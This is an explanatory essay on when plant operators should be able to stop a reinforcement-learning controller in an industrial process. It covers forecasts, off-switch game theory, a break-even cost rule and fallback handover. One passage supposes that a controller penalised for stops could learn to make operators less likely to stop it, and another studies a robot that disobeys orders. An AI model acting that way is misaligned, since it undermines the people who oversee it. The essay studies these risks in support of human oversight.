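# When Operators Should Be Able to Stop a Learned Controller in an Industrial Process

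## The controller, the simulation and the stop

A learned controller is software that sets the valves, pumps or setpoints of an industrial process by a rule learned from data or simulation, whereas a conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers are already in routine use. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the controller's supplier, reports that one has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Japan for more than four years. An operator, the person on shift who watches the process and can act on it, normally stays in the control room. With a fast simulator, the operator can see what the controller is likely to do to the process over the next hour and could stop it before anything goes wrong. The plant's designer has to decide when the operator should have that power,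 and the answer depends a good deal on what else is controlling the plant.

### The layers of plant control

Skogestad (2023) recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that when large continuous plants first appeared, around 1920, they needed one operator for each valve. That soon became impractical. A modern plant splits the work into layers, and each layer gives the layer below it setpoints, which are target values for a flow, a level or a temperature.

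The bottom layer consists of basic control loops. A loop measures one quantity, compares it with the setpoint and moves one valve to close the gap. Most loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which sets the valve position from the present gap, the gap accumulated so far and how fast the gap is changing. Process engineers often leave out the last term. An engineer can tune a PID loop with a very crude model of the process, or with none.

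The supervisory layer above chooses the setpoints for these loops and keeps the plant inside its limits. Many plants do this with combinations of PID loops and simple switching logic, while others use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC program uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's response, searches for the best sequence of moves over a coming stretch of time, carries out the start of that sequence, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. MPC became common in refineries and petrochemical plants at the end of the 1980s and spread more slowly elsewhere. A further layer for economic optimisation is described more often than it is installed. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* place the operator alongside the automatic systems in both of these upper layers, and list manual control as still common. So in many plants the operator does part of the supervisory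 layer's job by hand.

The layers can work independently because they run at different speeds. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond at least four times, and preferably ten times, more slowly than the one beneath. The factor of four comes from the response of a simple loop with time constant τ, which covers a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the way to a new setpoint in time t. After four time constants it has covered 98 percent, so it has practically finished responding to one instruction before the next arrives. At a ratio of three or less, the layers begin to interfere with each other.

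A learned controller usually sits in the supervisory layer. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, favour this arrangement for well-understood processes because proven control loops in the layer below keep the plant stable while the learned controller chooses their setpoints. These loops offer limited protection, since a PID loop follows a bad setpoint as closely as a good one. Some learned controllers bypass the loops and move valves directly.

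The safety system is separate automatic equipment that forces the plant into a safe state when a measured limit is crossed. The best-known kind is the safety instrumented system, which *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes as a set of sensors, logic units and final elements such as valves. Designers often keep it independent so that a fault in the ordinary control system cannot disable it, but some newer products allow the two systems to communicate or combine them in one device.

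### How a controller learns, and why it can surprise

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by scored trial and error. Write x for the state of the plant (its temperatures, levels and compositions), u for the controller's action and d for disturbances such as a change in the feed. The plant then moves from one moment to the next according to

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)),

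and each step carries a cost, for instance the distance from a setpoint or the energy used. The aim is to find a policy π, a rule u = π(x) that gives an action for every state, with the lowest expected total cost. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a reactor on a grid of temperatures and concentrations, where the action "high coolant" lowers the temperature by one cell nine times in ten and leaves it unchanged the tenth time. Over many trial runs the training procedure adjusts the policy towards actions that led to low total cost. Engineers usually run the trials in a simulator, because random experiments on a working plant are expensive and can be dangerous. The policy that comes out is typically a neural network, and no engineer chose its numerical weights.

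Nobody can tell from those weights what the controller will do in conditions that training did not cover. When the training data are a fixed set of plant records, Bloor and colleagues explain, the procedure has to estimate how well actions missing from the records would perform, and it tends to favour those it has overestimated. The standard methods for teaching a controller to respect a limit keep violations low on average over many runs, but they do not rule out a serious violation in a single run. The training simulator may also be crude. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that detailed models of chemical processes are often too slow to generate large amounts of training data.

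Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a crude simulator affects a learned controller, using a laboratory rig in which a motorised cart balances an upright pendulum. They trained one controller on a detailed model of the rig and another, with the same network design and algorithm, on a simplified model that left out friction. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. On the real cart, the controller from the simplified model failed to keep the pendulum up in three of five runs and oscillated rapidly in the other two. The controller from the detailed model held steady and recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees.

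The detailed model had given little warning of the failure, which is more awkward for anyone who plans to rely on a forecast. When Xu and Tran ran the weaker controller on it, the pendulum stayed up, and the only hint of trouble was that the cart swung slightly past its 0.2-metre limit. The weakness became plain when they tried some 81,000 starting conditions on the same model. The weaker controller succeeded from 20 percent of them and the better one from 57 percent. A pendulum is much faster and less forgiving than a distillation column, so the failure rates do not carry over to plants, but a failure could arise there in the same way.

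A learned controller can sometimes work in conditions it was not trained for. In the simulations of *Generalist AI Control* (2026), one kept a system of two masses and a spring on target under actuator limits absent from its training, while a conventional controller failed. Performance can also vary widely between tasks in the same plant. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a large language model choose the purity setpoints of a simulated distillation column every five minutes and compared it with a linear model predictive controller (MPC). The language model's accumulated error when moving the column to new targets away from its usual operating point was at most about 36 percent of the MPC's in the conditions that suited it best. Its error when holding the column steady against disturbances was about ten times the MPC's.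 An engineer who had seen only one of these tests would have badly misjudged the other. The practical remedy is to check how the controller performs on a model of the plant, starting from the plant's current state.

### From the forecast to the operator stop

The plant model is a simulator that predicts how the plant will behave if the learned controller keeps running. The operator sees this prediction, called the forecast. Engineers call the model a digital twin when live plant data keep it up to date.

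1. The plant model takes over the plant's current state from the latest measurements.
2. A copy of the learned controller receives that state and returns an action. The plant model computes the state a short time later, the copy responds to the new state, and the exchange repeats to the end of the forecast period.
3. The operator's screen displays the predicted temperatures, levels and flows next to their limits.
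4. The operator lets the controller run, or stops it. After a stop the fallback takes over, which may be conventional control loops, fixed rules or manual operation.

Step 2 needs the copy of the controller because a reinforcement-learning policy contains no written plan. It gives one action for one state, so someone has to run it forward to get a sequence of future moves. An MPC program already computes such a sequence and could display it.

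That makes the forecast different from the simulations operators already use to compare their own plans. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes a simulator for an operator comparing two aeration plans over the next 12 to 36 hours. An ordinary forecasting program extrapolates from past measurements and may not accept a control plan as input, but this simulator is given the future control moves, so only the plant's response is uncertain. With a learned controller in the loop, the moves must be predicted too. If the simulated temperature drifts away from the real one, the copy will respond to the wrong temperature, and the moves on the screen will differ from the real controller's.

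Neither simulation fully accounts for future disturbances. Simethy and colleagues feed their simulator a separate prediction of incoming flow and temperature, while Rosenthal's simulation holds the feed at its present value. A forecast therefore always depends on an assumption about the feed, and an operator who does not know that assumption cannot tell what the forecast leaves out.

Rosenthal's column comes close to the arrangement described here, with software in the operator's place. Each time the language model proposes setpoints, a program copies the state of the column, holds the proposed setpoints for 30 simulated minutes with the lower control layer running normally, and checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve ranges. If the simulated column breaks a limit or the simulation fails to finish, the program blocks the proposal and keeps the last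 setpoints that passed. Across 250 test configurations, the program intervened 590 times. In 534 of those cases, the column's operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a well-controlled column could not pass. Much of what looks like a controller's fault in a forecast can therefore result from where someone set the limits.

### Four kinds of halt

An operator stop is an action by an operator that takes control away from the learned controller, whether or not the plant shuts down. People discussing human oversight can easily confuse it with three other arrangements. The table compares them.

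| Arrangement | Who or what acts | On what grounds | Immediate effect | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The operator | A forecast, or anything else the operator has noticed | The fallback replaces the learned controller; the plant may keep running | The controller carries on |
| Approval mode | The operator | Each proposal, before it takes effect | An accepted proposal goes ahead; a rejected one does not | No new proposal takes effect |
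| Emergency stop button | Anyone who can reach it | Danger, seen or suspected | Equipment shuts down | The equipment keeps running |
| Automatic trip | The safety system | A measurement beyond a preset limit | The plant goes to its safe state | The trip happens anyway |

The last column matters most for a designer. In approval mode, the learned controller's proposals take effect only after an operator accepts them, so the plant loses some performance when the operator is distracted. With an operator stop, the same distraction lets a harmful plan run. But approval mode takes more labour, because a controller that proposes new settings every five minutes would require 144 decisions in a twelve-hour shift. An operator stop requires no decisions on most days, which makes it attractive but also means the operator may not be watching when a stop is needed.

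An emergency stop button is a poor substitute for an operator stop because it halts the machinery as well as the software. An operator who only had doubts about a forecast would have to shut down equipment to act on them. The automatic trip does not depend on a forecast or on anyone's attention, and it normally acts only once a measurement has reached its limit. The operator stop is meant for use before that point, and it leaves the safety system active.

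### An invented column

Later calculations use one example plant. The plant and all its numbers are invented.

The process is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, part of which returns to the column. The learned controller directly moves two valves, one that admits the steam and one that sets how much liquid returns at the top. It chooses new positions for both every five minutes, without waiting for approval. When an operator stops the controller, two PID loops take over the valves. A separate safety system shuts off the steam if the pressure in the column crosses a preset limit.

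The plant model takes two minutes to forecast the next hour, then immediately starts a new forecast from the latest measurements. A forecast based on the 10:00 measurements therefore reaches the screen at 10:02, with 58 minutes still to come. It is replaced at 10:04, when its measurements are four minutes old. If the column enters an unfamiliar state just after 10:00, the first forecast to include it starts at 10:02, and the operator can see the predicted consequences at 10:04 at the earliest.

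## Is an operator stop worth having?

An operator stop adds a person's judgement to the plant's other protections. Supporters cite operators' knowledge and the risk of unforeseen faults. Critics doubt that someone watching a screen will judge well, and object that this person takes the blame when things go wrong. Much of the disagreement is about how often a controller does harm, how often an operator notices, and how much harm a mistaken stop causes, so a short calculation can settle part of it.

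### What the operator can add

Operators often know things that no instrument measures, such as that a maintenance crew opened a bypass valve an hour ago or that a level gauge sticks in cold weather. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that a machine with exactly the right objective can still choose a disastrous action if it lacks one key fact that the person has. The operator could enter the fact into the control system, where the controller and the plant model can both use it. This works well for a sticking gauge if the software has a field for it. But the software has no field for a fact that nobody expected to matter, and the operator may have only minutes to act.

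Engineers also find it hard to write down in advance everything the controller must avoid. Suppose the cost function for the example column counts purity and steam use, but nobody thought to include the boiler that supplies the steam. The controller could then learn to swing the steam valve in ways that keep the product pure but upset every other unit on the same boiler. The operator would see the swings in the forecast and know that they would upset the other units.

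In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot could obey, or it could estimate from past orders what the person valued and act on that estimate. When the robot's model included everything the person might care about, acting on the estimate worked better than always obeying. When the model left something out, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and always obeying could work better. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience.

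In the same simulations, though, adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model did little harm, and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed. Engineers can therefore include limits that might not matter, and they can add each limit that an operator has had to enforce by hand. Over time, that leaves the operator with the cases nobody has met before, which are rare but which software handles worst.

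People usually want a stop on an AI system because it may have unknown faults. On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), he reasoned that engineers could trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but companies cannot tie an AI model's behaviour to its weights or training data. Any capable actor with access to important systems can also make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. Nadella therefore wants the controls to sit outside the model. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) links his statement to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted in unintended ways.

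Nadella was writing about AI models that companies deploy. His point about tracing faults also applies to a neural network that runs a column, but the word "always" applies less well. Pausing a software agent usually leaves its work where it was, whereas a column keeps boiling after its controller is stopped, and a stop at a bad moment can itself do damage.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on machines that learn what people want, argues that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for engineers to verify, and should work even if programmers have made large errors in the rest of the system. A switch that hands two valves to PID loops can meet that condition, but a forecast cannot, because it depends on a plant model and a copy of the controller. The operator should therefore be able to stop the controller when the forecast is missing or looks wrong.

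### Answerability and blame

Another argument for the stop is that someone must be answerable for what the plant does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists the gaps in responsibility that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identified in automated systems. There may be nobody in a position to prevent harm, nobody to blame for it afterwards, and nobody who can explain the decision to the people affected or to the public. An operator with a stop seems to fill at least the first of these gaps.

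The best-known reply comes from Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the 2018 Uber crash, in which the automated driving system failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, but often not the most culpable. The operator's failure to step in is also the part of the story most visible to outsiders.

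A forecast could make this worse. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible for harm. The occupants had no direct control, but people expected them to have foreseen the danger. After an accident at the example column, an investigator could find the forecast that predicted it, one of thirty in that hour, and ask why the operator did nothing.

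*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) proposes a measure of how much control an operator really has. In the control-room fault it analyses, the automatic alerts are so much more reliable than the operator's own judgement that a rational operator always follows them. The operator then contributes nothing to the outcome, so their measured causal responsibility is zero, although the law may still hold them fully responsible.

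So a stop button alone does not make anyone answerable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons, and a responsible person or institution must understand the system's capabilities and effects. The engineer who approved the controller and the manager who accepted its limits fit the second condition better than whoever is on shift. A company can make them answerable and still give the operator a stop. The objection about blame is then mainly to how companies and courts treat an operator who misses a bad forecast. Removing the button would reduce the operator's control, and the vehicle research suggests that it might not reduce the blame.

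### Human error and the automatic alternatives

People may also be bad at oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard that fails easily, since overseers may miss wrong outputs, intervene without effect or introduce new errors. It cites Ben Green's 2022 critique of oversight policies for the point that some oversight tasks may be impossible for anyone to do. Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in process control in 1983. She argued that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators' skills fresh and leaves them with the rare cases it cannot handle.

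Of these failings, only bad judgement can leave the plant worse off than it would be with no stop, because an operator who often stops a controller that is working properly causes losses. Inattention alone only reduces the value of a worthwhile stop. If a tired operator looks at half of the forecasts and judges those as well as before, the plant gets half the benefit and half the needless stops. An operator who always defers to the controller has the same effect as no stop at all.

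The other two cases carry an indirect danger. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. If a designer counts on an operator who is not watching, the designer may leave out another protection that would have worked.

An operator's advantage over a safety system or an automatic check is knowing facts and limits that are not in the software. A safety system does not tire or defer, and for harm that it reliably prevents, the operator can add little except an earlier and gentler response. But some damage occurs without crossing any limit that the safety system monitors. The example column trips only on high pressure, so impure product could flow into a storage tank for hours. An automatic check of the forecast, like the one Rosenthal used on a simulated column,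 would also catch the impurity, but only if someone had written down a limit for it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to find out when a machine that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it alone. The machine can take an action whose value to a person is U, which may be positive or negative. The person knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution for it, and its goal is to get the person as much value as possible. It moves first and has three options:

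- act at once, which gives the person U;
- switch itself off, which gives 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the machine off, for a value of 0.

If the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the other options. The person allows the action whenever U is positive and refuses it whenever U is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0 every time. Without the person, the machine has to make one choice for all cases, and the best it can get is the larger of the average of U and 0. In symbols,

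E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The difference between the two sides is the value of the person's right to stop the machine. If the machine would otherwise have acted, that value equals the average loss the person prevents. If it would otherwise have stayed off, the value equals the average benefit of the good actions the person lets through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the standard result that free information cannot hurt someone who uses it correctly.

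For the example column, suppose that over the forecast hour the learned controller usually does 20,000 dollars better than the fallback, but one time in a hundred does 500,000 dollars worse. Letting it run every time is worth 0.99 × 20,000 − 0.01 × 500,000 = 14,800 dollars on average. A perfect operator stops it in every bad hour and no others, which raises the average to 0.99 × 20,000 = 19,800 dollars, so the stop is worth 5,000 dollars per forecast.

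In a plant, the designer gives the operator the right to stop the learned controller. The controller sets valve positions and has no action that affects the stop button, so it cannot disable it. (If it kept learning in service and was penalised for each stop, training might favour actions that made the operator less likely to stop it.) The inequality still holds because it only compares averages, with the designer's uncertainty about the controller replacing the machine's uncertainty about the person.

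The result depends heavily on perfect judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. To study less extreme cases, they assumed a person who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more erratic person. If the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is

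σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override).

Here π′ is the slope of π, so the first term is large when the person is clearly more likely to allow better actions and U is very uncertain. P(override) is the chance that the person reverses the choice the machine would have made alone. The second term is the harm those reversals would do if they came at random. The total is negative when an erratic person oversees a machine that is almost certainly right.

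Under that formula, operators make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which is too optimistic for a control room. An operator who fitted it and needlessly stopped 5 percent of plans worth 20,000 dollars would almost never fail to stop one that would lose 500,000. Real operators can miss large losses because the forecast does not show them or because they are attending to something else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add time pressure and an inability to tell similar options apart, but mistakes in their main model also become rare when the difference in value between options is large.

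Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption and allow one error rate for good actions and another for bad actions. Benavoli and colleagues find this method artificial because it represents a mistaken person as someone trying to do badly. With only two options, their objection doesn't change the calculation, because a wrong choice has the same effect whatever its cause.

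The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption and found that waiting for the person's permission can lower the payoff even when the person reasons perfectly. In their example, only the person can see which version of an operating system a computer runs, and only the machine has information about which version some file-deleting code is written for. Running code for the newer version on the older one crashes the computer, while the opposite mistake does little harm. If the machine always waits for permission, the best average payoff is 1. If it waits only when the code is for the newer version, the average rises to 1.75.

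Garber and colleagues also proved that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. So if the operator sees only what the instruments already feed into the software, and the software evaluates it competently, the operator adds nothing. An operator is much better placed to add something if they have outside knowledge and a forecast that conveys most of what the controller is responding to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses a related limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged. In the original game, the person is the only source of information about whether the action is good, and other sources weaken the case for waiting. A plant has such sources, including automatic checks and additional measurements, so the fair comparison is between a plant with those checks and the same plant with an operator stop added.

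### The break-even rule

With separate error rates the game reduces to a rule that a designer can use. Call the moves that the controller would make over the forecast period its plan, and call the plan harmful if the plant would be better off with the fallback. Five quantities matter:

- p is the share of plans that are harmful;
- h, the hit rate, is the share of harmful plans that the operator stops;
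- f, the false-stop rate, is the share of harmless plans that the operator stops;
- L is the loss that a justified stop averts;
- C is the cost of a needless stop, including any danger from the stop itself.

Compare the plant with and without the stop. Nothing changes when the operator lets a plan run, whether it is harmful or not. With probability p·h the operator stops a harmful plan and saves L. With probability (1 − p)·f the operator stops a harmless one and loses C. The average gain per forecast is therefore

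G = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C,

and the stop pays when p·h·L exceeds (1 − p)·f·C. The expected values in Wängberg and colleagues' proof lead to the same condition. Rearranged, it reads

p / (1 − p) > (f / h) · (C / L).

If h = 0.7, f = 0.05, L = $500,000 and C = $20,000 for the example column, the right-hand side is 1/14 × 1/25 = 1/350, so the stop breaks even when there is one harmful plan for every 350 harmless ones.

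| Share of plans that are harmful (p) | Saved by justified stops | Lost to needless stops | Net gain per forecast | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,500 | 990 | +2,510 | 12% |
| 0.285% | 997 | 997 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 350 | 999 | −649 | 1.4% |

At p = 1 percent, the fallible operator saves about half of the 5,000 dollars that a perfect one would. Seven in eight of the stops are needless, and a manager looking only at that figure might abolish a stop that is saving money. The stop breaks even when the share of justified stops is C/(L + C), which is 3.8 percent here. Because L is 25 times C, one justified stop can pay for up to 25 needless ones. A plant can compare the share of justified stops in its own log with the break-even share without knowing p, h or f, although someone has to work out what each stopped plan would have done.

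The rates must refer to separate decisions, because successive forecasts, two minutes apart, cover nearly the same hour. If the operator had a fresh 5 percent chance of making a needless stop at each forecast, they would make about 36 a day, and the learned controller would hardly ever run the plant. It is more sensible to count one decision an hour. At p = 1 percent, the operator would then make a needless stop on most days and a justified one about every six days.

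L is easy to overstate because it counts only harm that the safety system would not prevent. Suppose an overpressure would cost 10 million dollars and the automatic trip fails one time in a thousand. If we ignore the cost of the shutdown that a successful trip causes, the operator's stop averts an average loss of only 10,000 dollars. With the other figures unchanged, one plan in eight would have to be harmful for the stop to pay for itself. Impure product in a storage tank counts in full, because no trip on the example column would prevent it. The rule uses averages, but a company that one large loss could bankrupt has reason to accept a stop that loses a little money on average.

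A designer can improve the result by choosing which forecasts the operator has to judge. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions in which oversight carries a penalty. At each step the machine either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees it. In one simulation, a machine had to cross a grid containing lava. The simulated person knew nothing about the task and could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. The machine learned to ask near the lava, the person learned to oversee there, and they finished the task without a violation.

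In that model the operator can intervene only when the machine prompts it, which is a poor basis for protection against unknown faults. A separate automatic check can instead select the forecasts for the operator to judge. Suppose p is 0.1 percent and the check flags 90 percent of harmful plans and 5 percent of harmless ones, so that about 1.8 percent of flagged plans are harmful. If the operator judges only those flagged, with the same hit rate and false-stop rate as before, the loss of 649 dollars per forecast becomes a gain of 265 dollars, averaged over all forecasts. The false-stop rate would probably rise, because the check flags the harmless plans that look worst, and the gain would disappear if that rate reached about 32 percent. The operator should also keep the right to stop an unflagged plan, because the check does not use every relevant fact.

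### Do better controllers make the stop less valuable?

If everything else stays fixed, the stop becomes less valuable as the controller improves. In the example, each fall of 0.1 percentage points in p, the share of harmful plans, reduces the average gain by 351 dollars, and with a controller that never did harm the stop would lose 1,000 dollars per forecast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their game, where the value of waiting falls as the machine's action becomes more reliably good. Improving the controller may also change the other quantities in ways that make the stop less valuable. A better controller outperforms the fallback by more, so interrupting it costs more. Engineers also tend to remove the obvious faults first, and an operator may find the remaining ones harder to recognise. If the hit rate fell from 0.7 to 0.2, the break-even share of harmful plans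 would rise from 0.285 percent to about 1 percent.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows p. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.285 percent, a plant would need about 1,050 separate plans in a row with no harmful one among them. At one plan an hour, that takes about six weeks. The test also assumes that future plans resemble past ones, and harmful plans are likely to cluster in unusual conditions. Rosenthal's language model could do well at moving a simulated column to new targets and still do badly at holding it steady. Six weeks of steady production would be weak evidence of how a controller would handle a change of feed. The four years of service that Control Global reports for a learned controller at ENEOS are much better evidence, but only for that controller and the conditions it has met.

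Uncertainty about p also favours the stop more than a designer might expect. The average gain is a straight-line function of p, so the designer needs only the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the designer sees a 90 percent chance that p is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that a hidden weakness in the controller makes p 3 percent. The average is 0.39 percent, which is above break-even, and the stop gains about 369 dollars per forecast. It is therefore worth having even though the designer is 90 percent sure that it loses money. As evidence of good behaviour accumulates, the 10 percent should shrink and the case for the stop weakens.

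Retraining reverses that process, because a retrained controller has new weights and its predecessor's record is only indirect evidence of how it will behave. Xu and Tran's two pendulum controllers shared a network design and an algorithm but differed greatly in reliability. A plant that removes the operator stop after a good year should therefore restore it with each new version. Alternatively, it could keep the stop throughout and ask the operator to judge forecasts closely only after retraining and in unfamiliar conditions.

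The designer has the most direct control over C, the cost of a needless stop. If C fell from 20,000 to 2,000 dollars, the stop would break even at p = 0.029 percent, and at p = 0.1 percent the loss of 649 dollars would become a gain of 250. At the lower cost, a controller would have to be ten times more reliable than at the higher cost before the stop lost money. Whether a plant can get the cost that low depends on what takes over when the operator presses the button.

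## What the plant does after a stop

The fallback, which runs the plant after an operator stops the controller, affects how much a justified stop helps and how much harm a needless one does. A designer can choose a fallback that holds the last settings, switches to conventional control, hands over to the operator, or shuts the plant down in sequence.

### What can take over

Holding the last settings is the simplest option and does almost no harm for a few minutes. It suits a process that settles by itself when nobody moves the valves. A tank with a fixed outlet valve does not settle, so if the inflow exceeds the outflow by one cubic metre an hour, three cubic metres of spare room will fill in three hours.

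The effect of a hold also depends on which settings the plant holds. Rosenthal's checking program for a simulated column kept the last approved setpoints while the control loops below continued to correct for disturbances. The learned controller on the example column moves its valves directly, so there are no setpoints to hold. During a hold, the valves would stay where they were, and nothing would correct for a change in the feed. If the controller had already made a bad move, the hold would keep the valves in the wrong position. Holding therefore works best as a pause with a time limit, after which another fallback takes over.

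Conventional control is the natural default for a continuous plant after a stop. The plant loses any performance advantage the learned controller had, but the operator doesn't need to do anything at the moment of the stop. Conventional control is safe if engineers have tuned the loops for the plant's current conditions. It can fail if the learned controller has moved the plant into conditions the loops have never handled, or if both controllers depend on the same faulty gauge. For example, a PID loop that reads a stuck temperature gauge will keep opening or closing the steam valve, however well an engineer tuned it.

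In that situation manual operation may be better, since an operator who knows the gauge is stuck can ignore it. Manual operation is reasonable when the process is slow, few valves need attention and the operator has recent practice. But it distracts an operator who may also be looking for the cause of the problem, and it fails when several quantities change together faster than one person can follow.

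A sequenced shutdown takes the plant step by step to a state where it can stay without active control. It makes sense when no other fallback can keep the plant within its limits. The plant loses production until it restarts, and both the shutdown and the restart carry risks. A designer should therefore give the shutdown a button separate from the operator stop.

The operator is choosing between the controller and the fallback, so they need a forecast for each. The plant model can run the second forecast from the same measurements with the fallback in control. For the example column, this would show whether the two PID loops could keep the product pure through a feed change that the learned controller was about to handle badly.

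### Handover without a jolt

A conventional loop that has been idle for hours can do harm as soon as it takes over. In its common proportional-integral form, the PID rule gives the valve position

u = K·e + I,

where e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, K is the gain, and I is a running total that grows at the rate K·e/T. The constant T, the integral time, sets how fast the total grows.

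Suppose the learned controller on the example column deliberately keeps a temperature 2 degrees below the loop's setpoint, with the steam valve 50 percent open. The idle loop keeps calculating, but its output does not reach the valve, so the gap never closes. With K = 1 percent per degree and T = 10 minutes, the running total grows by 0.2 percentage points a minute. Starting from 50 percent, the calculated position reaches fully open in a little over four hours. If the operator presses the button then, the steam valve jumps from half open to fully open.

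Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the plant. At every step, while the learned controller is running, the software reads the actual valve position and overwrites the running total with

I = u(actual) − K·e.

The loop's formula then gives the valve's current position, so the valve stays still at the moment of the stop and the loop moves it gradually from there. This is called bumpless transfer. The software has to update the total continuously because nobody knows when the operator will press the button.

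MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* demonstrates the effect with an MPC program on standby. In the simulation, the program controls the plant for 90 time units, an operator takes over for the next 90, and the program then resumes. If the program receives the actual plant input throughout, control returns smoothly. Without that signal, it calculates as if its own moves were reaching the plant. Its output climbs to its limit, its estimate of the plant's state becomes inaccurate, and the return to automatic control causes a large jump. A fallback on standby behind a learned controller is in the same position as this MPC program.

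Even after a smooth start, the loop will drive the temperature towards its own setpoint, which may be far from where the learned controller was keeping it. Engineers can start the setpoint at the present measurement and move it gradually to its normal value, but if they move it too slowly, the plant stays in the region that worried the operator. Bumpless transfer also preserves the learned controller's last mistake for a while. If the learned controller has just opened the steam valve 20 points too far, the loop closes it only as the temperature responds. For some valves, a designer may reasonably prefer to move them immediately to a known safe position, even if this causes a jolt.

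### Processes that are dangerous to switch off

An aluminium smelter makes metal in hundreds of electrically heated cells, called pots, connected in long potlines. The current that produces the metal also keeps it molten. In March 2026 an Iranian attack cut the power to the Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi. SMM's *EGA Al Taweelah Smelter to Take Up to 12 Months* (2026) reports that metal solidified inside the potlines and that the owner, Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), expected a full restart to take up to a year. Mining Weekly's *EGA restarts quarter of reduction cells at Al Taweelah smelter* reports that the company re-energised the lines between May and August and then had 315 of its 1,262 cells back in production, with around 1,000 people working on the recovery.

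The attack also damaged the site, so the loss of power explains only part of the delay. But the trade publication AlCircle gives similar figures for uncontrolled freezes in general, with restarts taking six to twelve months and a replacement potline costing around 100 million dollars. Even a controlled shutdown shortens the life of a pot's lining by 100 to 400 days, out of a normal 1,700 to 3,000. So when an operator stops the controller at such a plant, the current must stay on.

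A chemical reactor that produces its own heat may need stirring and cooling to stay safe. *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016) describes how workers at a factory near Milan shut down a batch on a Saturday morning in July 1976, at the end of the last shift before the weekend. They had removed only 15 percent of the solvent, although the instructions required them either to remove none or to finish removing it and then quench the mixture with water. After the shutdown, nothing stirred or actively cooled the contents. About six and a half hours later a safety disc burst, and the escaping cloud contaminated some 1,800 hectares with material including dioxin.

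The mixture as a whole was well below the 220°C at which the runaway reaction begins, so the cause was a puzzle for years. A later analysis traced it to the upper part of the reactor wall, which steam had heated to about 300°C. Without stirring, heat radiating from the wall could warm a thin layer at the surface of the mixture to between 220 and 230°C, enough to start the reaction. Nobody at the factory knew this could happen. A designer who assumes that an idle reactor is safe could make the same mistake.

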